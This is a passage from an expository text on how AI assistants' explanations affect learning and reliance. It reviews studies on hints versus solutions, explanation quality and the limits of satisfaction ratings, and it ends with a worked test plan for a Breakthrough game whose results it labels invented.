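Contractor and Reyes classified students by reading their conversations with ChatGPT. A week later, students who had used it for help such as explaining concepts scored 0.24 standard deviations above the group without AI. Students who had only used it to do the work for them scored 0.24 below, but they made up 9% of users, and the result could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on how students are classified. In the July version, which used a language model to classify them, 32% of users fell into this second category, and a week later they scored 0.19 standard deviations above the group without AI.

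The quality of a student's work is a poor guide to learning. Graders rated essays by students who had AI do the work 1.5 standard deviations above essays by students without AI. When the same students wrote alone a week later, those who had used AI did no better than the others.

### Hints instead of solutions

To find out whether hints cause better learning, a researcher has to assign them at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). As Fan summarises the results, students with an ordinary GPT-4 chat did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken alone. Students with a version that gave hints and withheld solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were not significantly different from those of students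 without AI.

The hints therefore seem to have prevented most of the harm, but they didn't produce a measurable gain over ordinary practice. The pattern was similar in a small study of when to give help, *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), in which students wrote hints for other people's faulty programs. Those who had AI help from the start averaged 4.75 on a later test, compared with 5.67 for those who got it only after trying and 5.70 for those without it. Only 62 of the 97 students took that test, and the comparison used a subset of them matched on prior knowledge, so the result is tentative.

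Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the one with hints, that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same tool. In four, the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't improve their exam scores. Stopping people from copying evidently isn't enough unless they do something more useful instead.

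A designer can also increase the penalty for requesting an answer. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve puzzles that involved ordering six objects from five clues, such as which object comes before another. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. In two of the conditions, they could request the correct place of one object, which was shown without an explanation. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request lost them 0.1 or 0.18 points.

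| Condition | Requests per person | Gain in correctly placed objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 1.95 |
| Help for 0.18 points | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Help for 0.1 points | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The order fits the idea that easy answers replace practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference between easy-to-get help and no help reached only p < 0.10 in a one-sided test. The three groups were equally accurate at the end, although people who had had easy-to-get help were slower.

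Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working alone before asking improved more, whereas the number of requests didn't predict improvement. The study didn't assign this time at random, so the result may again reflect differences between the people. If working alone first did cause the improvement, an assistant should give more weight to whether someone has tried the problem than to how often they ask.

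### What withholding the answer costs

The most obvious drawback is the extra time. The programmers who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, while those who learned more took 22 to 24. Those few minutes are well worth it for someone who will use Trio all year, but pointless for someone who will never use it again.

Users may also dislike being made to work. Access to AI made the undergraduates' task slightly more enjoyable, by 0.58 points on a ten-point scale (p = 0.063). In the exercise experiment, having to choose first left people feeling less competent. An annoyed user can switch to another assistant that gives the answer at once, and lose both the lesson and the designer's safeguards.

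Some learners can't use a hint even if they want to. A beginner asked "What do you think is wrong here?" may not know. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Students' odds of revising their work were almost three times as high after direct instructions as after questions that only prompted reflection. Feedback that combined the two worked best.

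Finally, a learner who isn't given the answer can reach a wrong one and remember it. A beginner told to look for two lines might miscount, take 3 and believe she has followed the advice. An explanation that withholds the answer at first should therefore give it at the end.

### An assistant for both kinds of user

An assistant that serves both people who want results and people who want to learn has to decide case by case. The following procedure combines the findings above, and designers should test it on real users before relying on it. The example is the programmer who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order.

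1. Look for signs of what she will do next. An exam next week points to a lesson, and a broken program at work points to code.
2. If she needs the result, or gives no sign, supply the code with a test she can run. Add one optional question about it, such as "What would go wrong if the function just returned a set?" A set, Python's structure for fast lookup, drops duplicates but doesn't keep the order. This costs her a line of reading, and if she takes it up she will be doing what the two best-scoring programmers did.
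3. If she wants to learn, ask for an attempt or a rough plan before giving any help, unless she has already shown one.
4. Give the smallest hint that lets her continue, and a more specific one if she is still stuck.
5. Give her the full solution whenever she asks for it, without making her argue for it.
6. Tell her whether her version is right, and explain the difference if it isn't.
7. Offer a similar problem to do alone.

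The hints for step 4 could be:

| Hint | Text | What is left for her to do |
|---|---|---|
| First | When you reach an entry, what do you need to know to decide whether to keep it? | find the idea |
| Second | Record the entries you have already processed, in a structure that can look one up without searching them all. | choose the structure and write the code |
| Third | Use a set for the record and a separate list for the result. | write the code |

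The second hint contains the whole idea, so a programmer who has seen sets before can start there. Someone who has never written a loop would need an example first, because none of these hints would show her how to begin.

For someone who needs both, like the trainee doctor, the lesson after the treatment can use a past case with a known outcome. The program shows her the facts of that case and hides its recommendation until she has committed to her own.

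## Testing whether the explanation worked

A programmer who asks an assistant for a function may have working code in ten minutes and still fail her exam next week. Whether the explanation worked depends on what she needed it for, so each purpose needs its own test:

| Purpose | What the person does in the test | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | decides whether to follow an agent that is sometimes wrong | accepts more right decisions and rejects more wrong ones |
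| Process explanation | predicts the agent's next action | predicts better than people who saw the same decisions unexplained |
| Teaching explanation | solves new problems alone, at once and after a delay | solves more than people who only practised |

The test in the last row is an *unaided test*, in which the user solves new problems without the agent or its explanations. Some of the problems should be ones where the property she learned doesn't apply. Otherwise, she could get full marks by applying it everywhere.

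### Measuring reliance

The simplest way to test a justification is to count how often people end up with the agent's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. But a person who gives the same answer as the agent may have reached it alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that most now ask for the person's own decision before showing the advice. Two situations then matter most:

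| Own first decision | Agent's advice | If she switches to the advice | If she keeps her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | the agent corrected her | she missed a correction |
| right | wrong | the agent misled her | she caught the error |

The designer can report how often people switch their decision in the first row and how often they keep it in the second. An explanation that only makes people more compliant will raise the first rate and lower the second.

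Asking people for a first decision can change how they use the advice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people decided best when they had to make a decision before seeing the recommendation. If the finished product will show its advice immediately, a test that asks for a first decision may make the explanation look better than it is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a control group where no first decisions are available. Suppose 40% of people without the agent disagree with its answer to a question, but only 10% of those who see its advice do. The acceptance rate is then 75%, because 30 of every 40 people who could have changed their minds did so.

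### Satisfaction and trust

Asking people what they think of an explanation takes much less effort. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) provide a satisfaction scale of eight statements, such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is satisfying", which users rate from 1 to 5. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. For trust, they suggest that a minimal scale could measure whether users trust the machine's outputs and would follow its advice.

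A user can answer all of these questions without having rejected a wrong recommendation, predicted an action or solved a problem. One question is whether the explanation lets her judge when to trust the tool, but her answer is only her opinion of her own judgment. The satisfaction scale also has no statement about the domain. Hoffman and colleagues treated the link between satisfying explanations and better performance as a hypothesis. They recommended measuring performance separately and warned that people can overestimate how well they understand complex systems.

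The 2020 experiments by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues show that users' ratings can favour an explanation that is worse at helping them catch the AI's mistakes. Participants judged whether the fat in a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the main group, 65 people saw two kinds of explanation: a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and pictures of four plates it considered similar. They trusted the AI more when it gave lists, and 63% preferred that version. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with both kinds. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the pictures but only 48% with the lists.

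Asking people to predict the AI's answers would not have revealed this difference either. Another 183 people did this and were right 64% of the time with each kind of explanation. They also preferred the pictures, while people who made the decisions themselves preferred the other kind.

Ratings by language models can be just as misleading. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* reports a trial in which 144 people learned to locate a fault in an electrical circuit with as few measurements as possible. The best first measurement splits the possible faults into two equal groups. The test also included finding blockages in water pipes and searching an ordered list, where the same strategy works. Language models had rated the system's explanations above hand-written ones that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. Yet people who read the system's explanations did no better in any of the three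 domains than people who studied alone.

### Explanations with no content

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested *placebic* explanations, which contain no useful information. They taught online participants two chess tactics: the fork, which attacks two pieces at once, and the pin, which attacks a piece that shields a more valuable one. Participants had up to ten practice puzzles. When they made a wrong move, an agent recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third saw the recommendation with an *actionable* explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then attempted five test puzzles without the agent's help.

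| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The actionable group did significantly better on the test than the placebic group (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than the group without explanations. The three groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the agent, or in how well they thought the agent explained its moves, so the ratings gave no sign that one explanation had taught more than the other. There could still be a modest difference in satisfaction, since 96 respondents in three groups are too few to rule one out. Shymanski and colleagues had also expected people to prefer a placebic explanation to none, but found no evidence that they did.

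The test result is also fairly weak evidence. The score for a puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds), so a player who found the two right moves in 50 seconds got the same score, 0.1, as one who tried ten moves in ten seconds. The researchers excluded unfinished, slow and error-filled attempts, which left 208 attempts by 70 people. They seem to have treated each attempt as an independent observation. If so, the p-value is too small, because attempts by the same person tend to resemble each other. They gave no pre-test, so the actionable group may have started out better at chess.

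### Predicting an agent without learning its game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) chose tests that suited their aim of finding out whether people understood an agent. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each decision it attacked an object in one of four areas, and it earned points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends. The 124 participants had no training in AI. One group saw only the agent's actions and their results. The other three groups also saw either maps of what the agent focused on, bars showing the points it predicted for each option, or both.

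Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing it, and at the end they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored the descriptions against a list of facts about the agent, for example that it tried to maximise its total score. People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The prediction results were less clear. On three of the decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best, and some participants complained of too much information. On two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

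Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected to lose points for harming friends even when it attacked an enemy. The agent had learned to expect this during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random, but it no longer made such attacks. Knowing about this mistake would help someone predict or repair the agent, but a player who adopted the same expectation would misjudge her own options. Anderson and colleagues never tested how well participants could play, so we can't tell from their results whether the explanations taught the game.

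People can also pass a prediction test without understanding the agent. If the agent always makes the best move in the test, a strong player can predict it by choosing the best move herself. The test therefore needs cases where the agent goes wrong. A more direct test for engineers is to have them look for faults. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a later experiment in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, in which people searched for ten known flaws in an agent's reasoning. Those who followed a structured review, predicting each action before seeing it explained, found more of the flaws, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real.

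### Output with the agent and skill without it

People who use an agent often produce better work, and it is tempting to take this as evidence that they are learning. Fan argues that the two need separate measurements. Let *Y* be the quality of the work someone produces with AI, *K*₀ her ability without AI at the start, and *K*₁ her ability without AI after a period of use. What she has learned is

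Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

and *Y* doesn't appear in it. She could raise *Y* by copying good answers while Δ*K* stays at zero. In a coding trial that Contractor and Reyes summarise, 275 people did an exercise with one of two AI assistants or with none. Both groups with AI scored higher on the exercise, but on a supervised test without AI they had gained no more knowledge than the group without it (differences of −0.07 and −0.01 standard deviations).

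Records of ordinary use can't easily supply the missing evidence. Fan compared 181 university students' grades on assignments, where they could use AI, with their grades on supervised exams, where they could not. The assignment grades were much higher, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the difference can't be attributed to AI. Fan therefore calls for tests that researchers design for this comparison, given without AI and after a delay, with some unfamiliar problems and a measure of ability beforehand. *Y* may be all that matters to someone who will always have the agent and only needs good output, but it still doesn't show whether she catches the agent's errors.

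### A worked test plan

Suppose a team wants to compare two explanations of an agent's moves in Breakthrough, a game in which each side tries to get a piece across the board. All results in this example are invented.

The first explanation compares the best few moves, giving their estimated chances and the likely continuation, which the player can check on the board. The second teaches the rule that, in a race to the far side, the player whose turn it is should run if they need no more steps than their opponent, unless a piece can capture their runner on the way.

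The team assigns people at random to four groups. One group only practises. The other three practise with the agent and see its recommendation alone, with the comparison, or with the race rule. The test has four stages:

1. Everyone chooses moves in 20 positions alone. This is the pre-test.
2. Everyone practises on 24 positions. They choose a move, and those with the agent then see its recommendation and may change their choice. Afterwards everyone learns the right move. The agent is wrong in eight positions.
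3. Everyone chooses moves in 20 new positions without the agent.
4. Two weeks later, everyone does the same with another 20 new positions.

Running wins in 14 of the 20 positions in each set, and some of those 14 look quite unlike the practice positions. Running loses in the other six because the opponent is closer or can capture the runner. The team also varies which set each person gets at which stage, so that the effect of an easy set isn't mistaken for learning.

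The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. The team settles on 0.35 standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of four positions, that is 1.4 positions out of 20. For a comparison of two groups, the number needed in each is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.35² ≈ 128

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. This many people also need to take the final test, so if a fifth are likely to drop out, the team would need to recruit 160 per group. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial of AI-assisted study for the American bar exam, had a similar retest after about four weeks, but with only 18 people per group. By the same formula, a difference would have to be at least about 0.93 standard deviations for a trial of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

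The team also decides in advance that its main comparison will be between the race rule and practice alone, two weeks later. With several main comparisons, it would need a stricter threshold and more people. Suppose 128 people per group finish, with these invented results:

| Group | Switched to right advice after a wrong first choice | Kept a right first choice against wrong advice | Pre-test | Two weeks later | Two weeks later, corrected |
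|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | – | – | 8.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Recommendation alone | 62% | 50% | 8.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| With the comparison | 75% | 70% | 8.4 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| With the race rule | 74% | 54% | 7.6 | 12.4 | 12.6 |

The last column corrects for differences in pre-test scores. Suppose that, within each group, people who scored one point higher on the pre-test scored half a point higher two weeks later. The comparison group started 0.4 points above the overall average of 8.0, so the team subtracts 0.2 from that group's later score. The race group started 0.4 points below the average, so the team adds 0.2. *AI Cosmos* makes the same kind of correction and also checks that the relation between earlier and later scores is similar in every group, which the method assumes.

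The comparison is the better justification because, although both explanations helped people accept right advice, people who saw the comparison resisted wrong advice far more often, perhaps because they could spot a mistake in the continuation. For teaching, the race rule is better. The group given the rule finished 1.6 positions ahead of the group that only practised (0.4 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.4 positions). The team should use the comparison when players are deciding whether to take the agent's move and the race rule when they are training to play alone.

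People who saw the comparison improved by 2.8 positions between the pre-test and the final test, while people who only practised improved by 3.0. After correction, the difference between the groups is about zero, with an interval of about −0.8 to 0.8, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. Without the practice-only group, the team could easily have concluded from the 2.8-position improvement that the comparison also teaches.

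The team should also report scores separately for the 14 positions where running wins and the six where it loses. The race group's 12.4 might be 9.0 on the first set and 3.4 on the second. Players taught a rule without the warning about captures could reach the same total with 11.4 and 1.0, but they would run into captures in real games.

### Errors that mislead

If a position from practice returns in the test, a player can answer it from memory, and changing only the colours of the pieces does little to prevent this. In the chess experiment the test puzzles were new, but each contained a fork or a pin, so a player who looked for those tactics everywhere was never penalised. Some test items should resemble the practice items but have a different answer, and others should look different but need the same idea.

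A test given right after an explanation can't show whether the learning lasts, because a person can hold a rule in mind for ten minutes and lose it by the next day. In the essay experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the AI group's lead shrank by almost half within a week. The right delay depends on when the user will next need the skill. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, retested people after about ten days. It stated beforehand that if the AI had produced lasting learning, the groups that had used it should still be ahead of those that had not.

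If the agent is always right, people do best by accepting all its advice, and "This move is the most advantageous" is as good a justification as any. The agent in the chess experiment always recommended the right move, so that experiment could not show whether explanations help people reject bad advice. The agent used in a test should sometimes err, and its errors should be ones the real agent makes. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated agents, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those of the system people will use.
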